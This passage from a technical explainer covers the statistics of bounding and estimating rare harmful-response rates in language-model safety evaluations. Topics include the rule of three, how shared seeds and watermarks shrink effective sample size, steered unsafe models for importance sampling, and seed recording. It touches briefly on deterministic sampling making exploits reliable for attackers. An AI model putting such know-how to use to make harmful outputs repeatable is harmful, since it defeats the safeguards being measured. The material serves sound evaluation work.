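For n = 3,000, the bound is 0.0998%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of tests of this size would find no failures.

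Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean independent samples | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this model's rate is below 0.1%. To get that probability, an evaluator has to specify how likely each rate seemed before the test. An evaluator who considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would be 95% sure after the test that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is practically the same number here.

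### Which prompts the bound covers

If the evaluator cares only about the 100 tested prompts, the 0.1% bound applies to their average failure rate, even if some fail more often. For a given average, a test with no failures is most likely when all the prompts have the same rate, which is the case the formula assumes.

The bound for any single prompt is much weaker, because it rests on only 30 responses. One prompt could fail 9.5% of the time, and if the other 99 never failed, the average failure rate would be 0.095%, just inside the bound on that average.

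More often, the evaluator wants to know about prompts that people will send later, and treats the 100 tested prompts as a random draw from them. Milletarì and Kundu explain that more attempts per prompt can make the uncertainty about a test's own average as small as one likes, but even perfect knowledge of the tested prompts leaves uncertainty about untested ones. If each prompt either always fails or never does, 30 responses to a prompt give no more information than one, and the bound for future prompts is 3%, even though the software sampled every response correctly.

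If all 30 responses to each prompt are identical, the evaluator has 100 trials instead of 3,000, so the bound is 3% even for the tested prompts.

### Design effect and effective sample size

Between these extremes, responses to the same prompt are partly dependent. Suppose each prompt has m responses, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. This correlation is 0 if the responses are independent and 1 if they are copies.

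Score each response 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each score has variance v = p(1 − p), and two scores for the same prompt have covariance ρv. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. With m responses there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the number of failures on one prompt has variance

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If different prompts are independent, their variances add up. For n responses in total, the variance of the observed failure rate is therefore

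(v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the samples were independent, the variance of the estimated rate would be v/n, so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Guo and colleagues found the same factor for votes among watermarked answers.

At ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 3,000 responses are then equivalent to about 194 independent ones, which gives a bound of about 1.5%.

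| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 1.29 | 2,326 | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 3.0% |

Extra responses to the same prompt soon add little information. As m grows, the effective number of responses per prompt approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, 30 responses to one prompt give as much information as 1.94 independent ones, and a million give no more than two would.

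When the bound is meant to cover future prompts, ρ reflects differences between prompts as well as any shared random numbers. For example, if 1% of prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail, two responses to the same randomly chosen prompt have a correlation of about 0.1, even if each response uses fresh random numbers.

### Why the 1.5% is approximate

The design effect describes the variance of the failure rate. A clean test depends instead on the chance that all 30 responses to a prompt are free of failure, and p and ρ alone don't determine that chance. The table shows three patterns of dependence, all with ρ at or very close to 0.5.

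| Pattern | Bound after 100 clean groups of 30 |
|---|---|
| If any response to a prompt fails, about half of them do | 1.5% |
| Each prompt has its own failure rate, which follows a Beta distribution | 0.75% |
| Each group is equally likely to be 30 copies or 30 independent responses | 0.20% |

In the last pattern, a group is clean with probability ½(1 − p) + ½(1 − p)^30. The probability that all 100 groups are clean is this expression raised to the power 100, which equals 5% when p is 0.196%. The bound is low because about half the groups contain 30 real trials, and a higher rate would probably have produced a failure in at least one of those groups.

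The effective sample size gives a figure near the cautious end of the possible range. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) says that a group contains at least one failure with probability no less than

(average number of failures)² / (average of the squared number of failures)

For small p and ρ = 0.5, this minimum is about 30p/15.5, or 1.94p, which is also the chance of a failure among 1.94 independent samples. So if the prompts are independent and the correlation is 0.5, the bound cannot be much higher than 1.5%, whatever the pattern.

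The harder problem is finding ρ. An evaluator would normally estimate it by comparing how often two responses to a prompt fail together, c, with how often one response fails, p:

ρ = (c − p²) / [p(1 − p)]

When a test finds no failures, the observed values of c and p are both zero, so the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. Thirty refusals are recorded as thirty zeros whether they are independent samples or copies, so the two cases can't be distinguished from these results.

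The evaluator has to estimate ρ from something else, such as prompts on which the model fails often or knowledge of the serving software. Neither is a perfect substitute, because random numbers that strongly affect one kind of outcome may hardly affect another. Without good evidence about ρ, the evaluator can assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and report an upper bound of 3%. That bound holds for any dependence between responses to the same prompt, as long as different prompts are independent.

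### When different prompts share random numbers

Context-seeded sampling can also make responses to different prompts dependent. Many watermarks compute their random numbers from the last few tokens, which may be the same for every prompt at the start of a response.

According to Guo and colleagues, vLLM's default watermark uses only the last four tokens of the response as context and treats everything before the response as padding. The context for the first token is therefore always four padding symbols, so vLLM's keyed function produces the same random numbers for the first token of every response. A watermark that also hashed the prompt's tokens would have the same effect if the chat template ended every prompt with the same marker and that marker filled the context.

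It is less clear what other watermarks do. Sander and colleagues define TextSeal's context as the last generated tokens, which suggests that it excludes the prompt, but their definition doesn't specify what fills the context before any tokens have been generated. SynthID-Text, introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), computes its seed from the key and a short window of the most recent tokens. Guo and colleagues use a window of four tokens to match deployed systems. At the start of a response, the window could hold either the end of the prompt or padding, and either could be the same for every prompt. Anthropic says that Claude's version uses a few preceding words, but doesn't say whether these can include words from the prompt.

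The question affects many evaluations because Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all its recent models, including when accessed through other companies' cloud services. For some older models, such as Opus 4.6, the watermark may not appear reliably if the user changes the temperature or top-p. An evaluator who changes these settings may therefore also change the source of the random numbers.

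To see what a shared first token could do, suppose that a model begins every response with either a refusal or "Sure", and that the response fails exactly when it begins with "Sure". On a given prompt, "Sure" has probability a. Under the Gumbel-max rule, the two openings race each other with waits of E₁/a for "Sure" and E₂/(1 − a) for the refusal, where E₁ and E₂ are the values of −log ξ for the two tokens. "Sure" wins if

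E₁/a < E₂/(1 − a)

which we can rearrange as

E₁/(E₁ + E₂) < a

The left side, t, depends only on the key. It is uniform between 0 and 1 over randomly chosen keys, but fixed under any one key. Every prompt whose a exceeds t gets a harmful response, and the rest get a refusal.

If the failure probability a is 2% for each of the 100 prompts, 3,000 independent responses would contain about 60 failures. If every response uses the same pseudorandom number t, all 3,000 are refusals under 98% of keys and failures under the other 2%. The test then amounts to one trial, so observing no failures gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

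Real models have many possible openings, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose one prompt gives "I" a probability of 0.6, "Sorry" 0.3 and "Sure" 0.1, while another prompt swaps the first two. Both responses begin with "Sure" only if it wins both races. "I" and "Sorry" are each six times as likely as "Sure" under one prompt and three times as likely under the other. The larger ratio for each word determines the chance that "Sure" wins both races, which is 1/(1 + 6 + 6), or 7.7%. Independent responses would both begin with "Sure" only 1% of the time. The correlation between the two outcomes is about 0.74, even though the prompts favour different refusals.

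If two responses begin with the same token, the context for their second token is also the same. A stock refusal such as "I can't help with that" could keep responses to different prompts identical for several words.

This is an inference from how the software works, because Guo and colleagues measured agreement only between responses to the same prompt. Another of their results supports it indirectly. They ran watermark detectors on 6,000 responses without a watermark, ten for each of 600 mathematics problems, at a threshold that should wrongly flag 1% of them. The detectors flagged between 0.28% and 6.68%, depending on the key, the method and the answer format. Even if the ten responses to each problem were copies, chance would rarely move the rate by more than about one percentage point. Their explanation is that responses following the same template get the same keyed numbers, so a key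 can raise or lower all their scores together. This shows that a key's effect may not average out across hundreds of different prompts.

How much this matters for safety tests depends on which tokens determine whether the model refuses. A reasoning model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its first token may have little effect on the outcome. SynthID-Text should also produce weaker dependence between samples, since it chooses among randomly drawn candidates. vLLM's "all" mode avoids the shared first token.

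But even a weak correlation between prompts can be costly because there are so many pairs. Let r be the correlation between outcomes on different prompts. Each response has m − 1 partners on its own prompt and n − m on other prompts, so the design effect becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ + (n − m)r

With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.01, the design effect rises from 15.5 to 45.2. This reduces the effective sample size from 194 to 66 and raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.5% to about 4.4%. Adding prompts can't raise the effective sample size above 1/r, which is 100 here.

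### Estimating rare failures with an unsafe model

Even with independent samples, counting failures becomes impractical when they are very rare. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean responses. Measuring a rate takes more data than bounding it. Angell and colleagues give the example of ten failures in 10,000 responses, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. (They print the upper limit as 1.8 × 10^−4, evidently a slip for 10^−3.)

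Their alternative is importance sampling. The evaluator draws responses from an unsafe version of the model, which fails much more often, and gives each failure a weight to correct for this. The weight of a response is

(its probability under the real model) / (its probability under the unsafe model)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the harmful responses, divided by the number of responses.

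For example, suppose the real model gives a particular harmful response with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe model gives it half the time. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 responses from the unsafe model will be harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of 4.5% of that value. A sample of 500 responses from the real model would most likely contain no failures.

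Angell and colleagues make the unsafe model by steering. They average the model's internal activations over safe examples and over unsafe examples, then add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model is writing. Too much steering can produce responses that no longer resemble the real model's failures. To limit this, they blend the steered model's token probabilities with the real model's, and can switch back to the real model after the first few tokens. Tokens after the switch have the same probability under both models, so they don't affect the weight. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point with a search that uses a tenth of the prompts.

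On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 steered responses mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting failures in ordinary responses, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates around 0.0001. It also worked for estimating rates of flattery and made-up facts, and it helped most where failures were rarest.

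The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 ordinary responses contained no failures, since there was nothing to compare with. It therefore supports the method only for rates down to about one in 10,000. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10^−12 for Phi-4, and can't feasibly be checked by counting failures in ordinary responses.

The main statistical risk is a kind of failure that the unsafe model rarely produces. Suppose the real model fails in two ways, each with probability 0.00005. The unsafe model produces one of them half the time and the other once in a million responses. With 500 samples, the evaluator will almost always miss the rarer one and report about 0.00005, half the true rate. About one evaluation in 2,000 will sample the rarer one, give it a weight of 50, and report a rate of at least 10%. These occasional large overestimates balance the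 underestimates on average, so the estimator is unbiased even though nearly every estimate is too low.

For the same reason, the rule of three doesn't apply to a set of steered responses that contains no failures. The rule would bound how often the unsafe model fails, and the real model might have failures that the unsafe one hardly ever produces.

Importance sampling assumes independent draws from the unsafe model, and that the evaluator knows the exact probabilities used to draw them. If the responses were all copies of one draw, the estimate would still be right on average but very noisy. In the example above, 500 copies would give an estimate of either 0 or 0.0002, each half the time. Top-p sampling can bias the estimate if it stops the unsafe model from writing a harmful response that the real model could give.

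The method needs access to the model's weights, so the evaluator usually runs the software and can turn off a watermark. Leaving a watermark on is a less likely mistake than splitting the work among several jobs that all start from the same seed.

### RareTrap

Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails on one prompt, while RareTrap estimates how often randomly generated prompts cause a failure. Eshra and colleagues used RareTrap to study extremely long and repetitive responses. It requires only the text of the responses, so it also works on models whose weights are private.

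The program turns a short list of normally distributed random numbers into a prompt. It maps the list to points in a second model's token embedding space and takes the token nearest to each point. The same list always produces the same prompt, and a small change to the list tends to produce a similar prompt.

It then approaches the rare event in stages. Suppose a failure is a response of more than 10,000 tokens, and the program starts with 100 random prompts:

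1. The ten longest responses exceed 1,000 tokens, so the program estimates that 10% of prompts reach this length.
2. Starting from those ten prompts, it makes small random changes and accepts a change only if the new response also exceeds 1,000 tokens. It continues until it has 100 prompts of this kind.
3. The ten longest of the new responses exceed 4,000 tokens, which gives another factor of 10%.
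4. It repeats the process from those ten prompts, and 20 of the next 100 responses exceed 10,000 tokens.

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002. Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. By comparison, 200 clean responses to ordinary random prompts would show only that the rate is below about 1.5%.

The prompts within a stage aren't independent, because many descend from the same starting prompt and the program counts the old prompt again when it rejects a change. The estimate therefore has a larger error than it would with the same number of independent prompts, for the same reason as in the design effect.

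RareTrap uses greedy decoding, so shared random numbers can't affect the responses. Context-seeded sampling with a fixed key would also work, provided the key and the prompt determined the whole response. The estimate would then be the share of prompts that fail under that key. Fresh sampling would be less suitable, because a prompt might produce one long response by chance and the program would treat it as a prompt that always produces long responses. Rounding errors on a busy server could have a similar effect.

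Each run still needs fresh random numbers for generating and changing the prompts. Two runs that start from the same seed will test the same prompts, so agreement between them will not be a replication.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues use the failure rates of tested prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be among a much larger number of new ones. Let F be the share of prompts whose failure rate is at or below some threshold. If n new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is

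1 − F^n

For instance, if 0.1% of prompts fail more than 10% of the time, 5,000 new prompts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one of them.

This works only for thresholds that some of the tested prompts exceed. If none do, F appears to be 1 and the formula predicts no risk. Forecasters can use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to extend the pattern among the worst tested prompts to prompts worse than any they have seen.

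Jones and colleagues mostly relied on prewritten harmful answers because measuring each prompt's failure rate by sampling took too much computation. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates instead. They took all 7,725 rewordings from their red-teaming test and used a random 30% to forecast the worst failure rates among the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but a random split puts some rewordings of almost every request in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can forecast failure rates for new wordings of requests already in the sample, which is easier than forecasting them for new requests.

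Shared random numbers would distort a forecast based on counted failures. Suppose every prompt has a 1% failure rate, and an evaluator samples each one 30 times with the same random numbers, getting 30 copies of one response. About one prompt in 100 would appear to fail every time, and the rest would appear never to fail. The evaluator would then forecast that 1,000 new prompts almost certainly include at least one that always fails, even though none would have a failure rate above 1% under fresh sampling. The forecast would be correct for a system that fixed one outcome per prompt, if outcomes were independent across prompts.

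## Testing for independence and restoring it

Evaluators can often tell whether samples share random numbers, but no single test detects every kind of reuse. Those who control the seeds can prevent most reuse by giving each sample its own recorded seed.

### Counting identical responses

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. Twenty independent answers are all the same with probability

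0.6^20 + 0.4^20 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 27,000. An evaluator who knew about the 60/40 split and got twenty identical answers could be confident that the samples weren't independent.

An evaluator who doesn't know the split can't conclude anything from twenty identical answers, because a model that nearly always says "yes" would often produce them too. Estimating the split from those same answers doesn't help, because the estimate is 100/0, which makes identical answers certain. Evaluators usually have this problem with harmful requests, since a well-trained model refuses nearly every time.

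It is better to count copies on a prompt that has many possible responses. Asking for a coin toss is a poor choice, since GPT-4o picked tails 1,000 times out of 1,000 in Misaki and Akiba's test. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, used the prompt "This is the story of" and discarded short responses. They were looking for watermarks that keep a fixed list of random numbers and start each response at a random place in it. If the list has K starting places, each has probability (1 − 1/K)^n of never coming up in n responses. The expected number of different responses is therefore

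K × [1 − (1 − 1/K)^n]

The formula also applies to software that picks its seeds at random from a small range. For K = 100, a hundred story openings would include only about 63 different ones. For K = 10,000, a hundred openings would all be different in about 61% of tests, so the evaluator would need a larger sample to detect the repetition. A thousand openings would include about 48 repeats.

Varied stories don't show that short refusals are independent, because under some watermarks only the longer responses diverge.

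### Comparing agreement with token probabilities

If the serving software reports token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how often independent samples should agree. The probability that two independent first tokens match is the sum of the squared token probabilities, S, which is 0.46 in the three-token example. An evaluator could collect 200 responses and split them into 100 pairs. If the responses are independent, about 46 pairs should have matching first tokens, with a standard deviation of 5, so 90 matches would rule out independence.

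The formula from Guo and colleagues, agreement = S + ρκ(1 − S), also gives the strength of the dependence. Here ρκ is (0.90 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46), or 0.81, so the two responses in a pair share their random numbers about 81% of the time, close to the 82% expected from vLLM's two-key watermark at its default setting.

The test must use the sampler's probabilities after any temperature and top-p adjustments but before the watermark is applied. It cannot detect dependence where one token has a probability near 1, such as the opening bracket of a JSON response. It can also miss dependence that begins later. In vLLM's "all" mode, for example, the first tokens get new random numbers, but a shared phrase can still make the answers match from that point.

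For this reason the evaluator should also test the token that decides the result. Two responses may reach that token through different reasoning and so have different probabilities, p and p′, for each answer. If the two tokens are sampled independently, they match with probability equal to the sum of p(a) × p′(a) over all answers a. For example, if a grader choosing between "pass" and "fail" would write "fail" with probability 0.7 after one chain of reasoning and 0.4 after another, two independent verdicts match with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. The evaluator can average this probability over many pairs and compare it with the observed rate of agreement.

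### Restarts, random strings and other prompts

To check whether a server reuses the same seed each time it starts, an evaluator can send twenty requests that produce long, varied responses, restart the server and send the requests again in the same order. If responses in the same position in the two runs match, the server has probably reused its random numbers. Rounding errors can make otherwise identical responses diverge partway through, so it is better to compare the openings than the full texts. Customers of a hosted model can't run this test because they can't restart the server.

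Adding a random string to the prompt bypasses a response cache, so the model generates new text. It also changes all the random numbers if the software seeds its generator with a hash of the whole prompt. If the duplicate responses then disappear, the cause was probably either caching or seeding from the prompt.

If the copies remain, the model may be repetitive or the software may still be reusing random numbers. Guo and colleagues tried random strings with vLLM's default watermark. That watermark ignores the prompt, so the strings affected the output only by changing the token probabilities. The table shows the share of trivia questions to which Qwen2.5-7B gave ten identical responses.

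| Format | No watermark | Default watermark | Default watermark and random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 36% | 99.9% | 81% |
| Step by step | 2% | 88% | 41% |
| JSON | 0% | 99% | 42% |

An evaluator who saw only the 81% figure might conclude the model was repetitive. The random string, like any rewording, can also change the failure rate.

Comparing different prompts can reveal whether they share random numbers. Suppose a model starts its response to each of twenty prompts with either "Sure" or "I", and the probability of "Sure" rises across the prompts in equal steps from 2.5% to 97.5%. With independent random numbers, a prompt near 30% may produce "Sure" while one near 60% produces "I". If every prompt gets the same random numbers under the Gumbel-max rule, all prompts above some cutoff probability produce "Sure" and all those below it produce "I", as shown earlier. Independent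 samples would split this cleanly only about 1% of the time. Real models have more than two possible openings, which makes the split less clean.

Gloaguen and colleagues designed a related test for watermarks that make some tokens more likely. They gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "I bought" followed by a repeated digit, and asked it to finish the sentence with a random fruit from a list of four. Changing the digit changes the watermark's context, but changing the verb doesn't, because the verb is too far back. If the model repeats the sentence in its response, context-seeded sampling should produce a similar pattern, in which the fruit changes with the digit but usually stays the same when only the verb changes.

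The table shows what each test would find for different causes of reuse.

| Cause | Copies within one run? | Copies after a restart? | Does a random string remove them? | Do different prompts share random numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same seed sent with every request | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Same seed at every start-up | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Response cache that ignores the sample's number | Yes | Yes, if stored on disk | Yes | No |
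| Random numbers computed from the whole prompt and response so far | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random numbers computed from the last four response tokens | Yes, mainly for short responses | Yes, mainly for short responses | Partly | Yes |

### A seed for every sample

An evaluator who can set the seeds can make samples both reproducible and independent by computing each seed as

seed = hash(master seed, prompt identifier, sample index)

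and recording all four numbers. Sample 23 of prompt 17 then gets the same seed whether the evaluation runs without interruption or crashes and resumes on another machine. Every sample has a different input to the hash, so the samples are independent for practical purposes, provided that the evaluator fixed the master seed before seeing any results. Including the prompt identifier also stops different prompts from sharing random numbers.

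Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, recommend the same approach for simulations of epidemics. In their example, the simulation uses an extra random number for each person given a placebo vaccine, to check whether the vaccine worked. This shifts every later draw, so the simulated epidemic changes even though the vaccine has no effect. An evaluation that draws all its samples from one generator has the same weakness, because retrying a failed request can change every later sample.

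The hash must keep its inputs separate, because joining them as text would turn both prompt 1, sample 12 and prompt 11, sample 2 into "112". NumPy's *Parallel random number generation*, part of the documentation for Python's main numerical library, recommends passing the numbers as a list, which NumPy then mixes thoroughly. With a million seeds, the chance that any two give the same starting state is about 1 in 2^88. Some serving programs may accept only shorter seeds. With 32-bit seeds, there is about a 0.1% chance that at least two of 3,000 samples will share a seed, and the evaluator can check for duplicates before starting.

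Parallel jobs often seed each worker by adding its number to a base seed. NumPy's documentation labels this "UNSAFE! Do not do this!" Ten workers with a base seed of 42 use seeds 42 to 51. A second run with a base seed of 43 uses seeds 43 to 52, so nine of the ten seeds repeat.

verl, a library for training language models by reinforcement learning, uses this kind of addition in its deterministic mode, which is off by default. According to Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, verl gives each request a seed equal to the base seed plus the number of the model copy that handles it. Eight copies with a base seed of 42 would use only seeds 42 to 49. If each response took a separate request, 30 responses to one prompt could include at most eight different ones. This is a reasonable way to reproduce a training run, but an evaluator shouldn't count those responses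 as 30 independent samples.

The hashed seeds don't help if the server ignores them or if a watermark supplies the random numbers. If there is a watermark, the evaluator can ask the company to turn it off for the test. If that isn't possible, the cautious choice is to treat all responses to one prompt as a single sample.

### Caches that keep samples independent

Evaluators can use a cache without getting the same response every time. In Inspect, for example, users can add their own labels, called scopes, to the details that a new request must match before the cache returns a stored response. An evaluator who gives each run a different label can therefore pool two runs without the second reusing responses from the first.

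*Cache Saver* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes a cache that stores a list of responses for each prompt. It is meant for programs that solve a problem by searching through many possible steps and often send the model the same prompt more than once. Each search has its own namespace, a label the cache uses to track which responses that search has already received.

Suppose search A requests three responses to a prompt and the model generates R1, R2 and R3. If search B then requests four, it gets those three from the cache and a new response, R4. If search A later requests two more, it gets R4, which it hasn't received before, and a new response, R5. Neither search receives the same draw twice, so the samples within each search are independent.

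Cache Saver lowered costs by about 25% on average across five search methods and five tasks. Over ten runs, average quality was statistically indistinguishable with and without it. The similar averages are weak evidence of independence, because reusing responses can distort pass@k without changing an average. A stronger reason to expect independence is that the cache never gives a search the same draw twice.

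But the two searches are not independent of each other. Search A's five responses and search B's four come from only five draws, so an evaluator shouldn't pool them as nine independent samples. Sharing draws does help in comparing the searches, because chance favors neither one when the same question gets the same draw in both.

### Sharing seeds to compare two models

Giving two models the same random numbers can make the difference between them easier to measure. Let A be 1 if the old version of a model fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be the same for a new version. Then

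Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

If the two versions use independent random numbers, the covariance is zero. If shared numbers make them fail together, the covariance is positive and the difference varies less.

Suppose the old version begins its response to a harmful request with "Sure" 10% of the time and the new version does so 8% of the time. If the two versions are sampled with independent random numbers, the variance of the difference for each pair of responses is 0.0900 + 0.0736 = 0.1636. Suppose instead that both use the same uniform number u under the inverse-CDF rule, so that the old version begins with "Sure" when u is above 0.90 and the new one does when u is above 0.92. Both then begin with "Sure" on the same draw 8% of the time, so the covariance is 0.08 − 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.072, and the variance drops to 0.0196. To measure the difference with a standard error of half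 a percentage point, the evaluator would need about 6,500 independent pairs but only about 780 pairs with shared numbers.

The gain is usually smaller for whole responses, because each model is continuing different text once the responses diverge. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain with Llama models and the Gumbel-max rule. It compared models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about college computer science, asking each question ten times with different seeds. Sharing seeds between the models reduced the number of samples needed to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 0.034 by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, but there was essentially none for very different ones. The method also requires the models to have the same vocabulary.

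*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports the same condition for an economic simulation: shared seeds reduce the variance when the outcomes are positively correlated and make no difference when they are uncorrelated. If the correlation were negative, shared seeds would increase the variance.

Shared seeds don't change the expected difference between two models' average scores, but they can change win rates, which measure how often a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge six models' responses to 500 questions. With independent seeds, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it tied for first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared seeds, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the uncompressed model ranked first alone. Ties between responses were more common with shared seeds because similar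 models more often gave equally good responses.

They also give an example in which the order of three models changes completely. The table shows each model's probability of giving the better of two answers to each question.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average win rate, independent seeds | Average win rate, shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 15.5% (third) | 5.3% (first) |
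| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 15.7% (second) | 2.3% (third) |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 16.2% (first) | 3.0% (second) |

Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent advantage under independent seeds may come from the randomness of the responses. But the discrepancy also depends on counting wins and ignoring losses. In this example, a model's wins minus its losses equal the difference in average success, whether or not the seeds are independent. Models 1, 2 and 3 have average success rates of 70%, 69% and 69.5%, so model 1 ranks first and model 2 last.

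*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that shares whole responses between an original model and its updated version. The software draws a response from the original model and reuses it for the updated one when possible. For example, if a response has probability 0.5 under the original model and 0.4 under the updated one, the software reuses it 80% of the time. Otherwise, it draws a replacement from the responses that are more likely under the updated model than under the original, so that each model's responses still follow its own distribution.

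When both models give the same response, its score cancels from the difference between their failure rates, so it doesn't need to be scored. In three training runs of a small model, this lowered the cost of generating and scoring responses by 46 to 51% at about the same precision. An evaluator who also wants each model's failure rate must still score every distinct response. Each new sample from the same model also still needs a new seed, even if several models share that seed.

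### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab treats varying responses to identical requests as a defect that engineers can fix. Fixing it makes results reproducible and can also help with training. In one of the lab's reinforcement learning experiments, the training and sampling software calculated slightly different token probabilities, and the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training ran smoothly when the two calculations matched exactly, and a statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse.

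Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism should not be the default, because a language model defines a distribution over responses and looking at only one can miss the dangerous ones. They distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism means the output is identical every time. Distributional reproducibility means output frequencies stay stable across seeds and hardware. Semantic stability means the meaning stays the same even if the words change. They accept that bitwise determinism is extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some audits.

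The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Thinking Machines Lab wants to remove variation caused by rounding, while most of Joshi and colleagues' evidence concerns greedy decoding, which removes sampling. Software can remove rounding variation and still sample, as SGLang's deterministic mode does when each request has its own seed.

Suppose an evaluator sends a prompt 3,000 times, using and recording a different seed each time. Anyone with the same setup can reproduce any of the responses exactly, as Thinking Machines Lab wants. The responses also give the same information about the distribution as fresh samples would, which is what Joshi and colleagues want.

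Recording seeds also addresses part of Joshi and colleagues' objection that determinism makes exploits reliable. If the server chooses a new seed for each request and keeps it in a private log, the developer can replay a failure but an attacker can't. This protection is lost if users can choose their own seeds or the software computes the random numbers from the prompt.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about defaults and speed. In SGLang's deterministic mode, an evaluator who keeps the default seed gets the same response each time they sample a prompt, which is the problem Joshi and colleagues warn about. Hu and colleagues report that verl's deterministic mode typically reduces throughput by 10 to 30%, and by more if a reward model must be deterministic too. The mode doesn't cover agents that use tools over several turns, because the tools take varying amounts of time, which changes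 the order in which requests reach the server. Recorded seeds can still keep these agents' samples independent, but may not reproduce them exactly.

### What a report should disclose

Writing "temperature 1, fixed seed" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. For the earlier test of 100 prompts with 30 responses each, an adequate statement might read:

> We sent each of 100 prompts 30 times, in separate requests, at temperature 1 and with no top-p limit. We chose a master seed before the first run and computed each request's seed from the master seed, the prompt number and the sample number. We publish all 3,000 seeds. The response cache and the watermark were off. Two jobs generated the responses and shared no seeds. The 3,000 responses include 2,214 different texts. On a separate test prompt, 44 of 100 pairs of first tokens matched, compared with 46 expected. We did not test the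 sampler that customers use, which adds a watermark.

The statement should also name the serving software, its version and the hardware, because rounding differences between setups can change responses even when the seeds are the same.

The deployed sampler can differ from the tested one by design or by accident. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. It made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into responses to English prompts. Testing a separate, correctly working sampler would not have revealed the bug.

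Karvonen and colleagues' method can check a deployed sampler if the auditor has the model's weights and the seeds. The auditor runs a response through a trusted copy of the model and uses the recorded seed to work out which token the sampler should have picked at each step. When the software is working properly, more than 98% of the response's tokens match the expected ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

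This check confirms that the recorded seed produced the response, but not that different responses had different seeds. Three thousand duplicate responses from seed 0 would all pass, so the auditor must also check the list of seeds for repeats. Tests that compare response distributions without using seeds can miss duplicates too. Karvonen and colleagues describe one such test that draws a single response to each prompt from the deployed service and compares it with about 100 from a trusted copy. A service that always returned the same response to a repeated prompt could pass, because the test never repeats a prompt.
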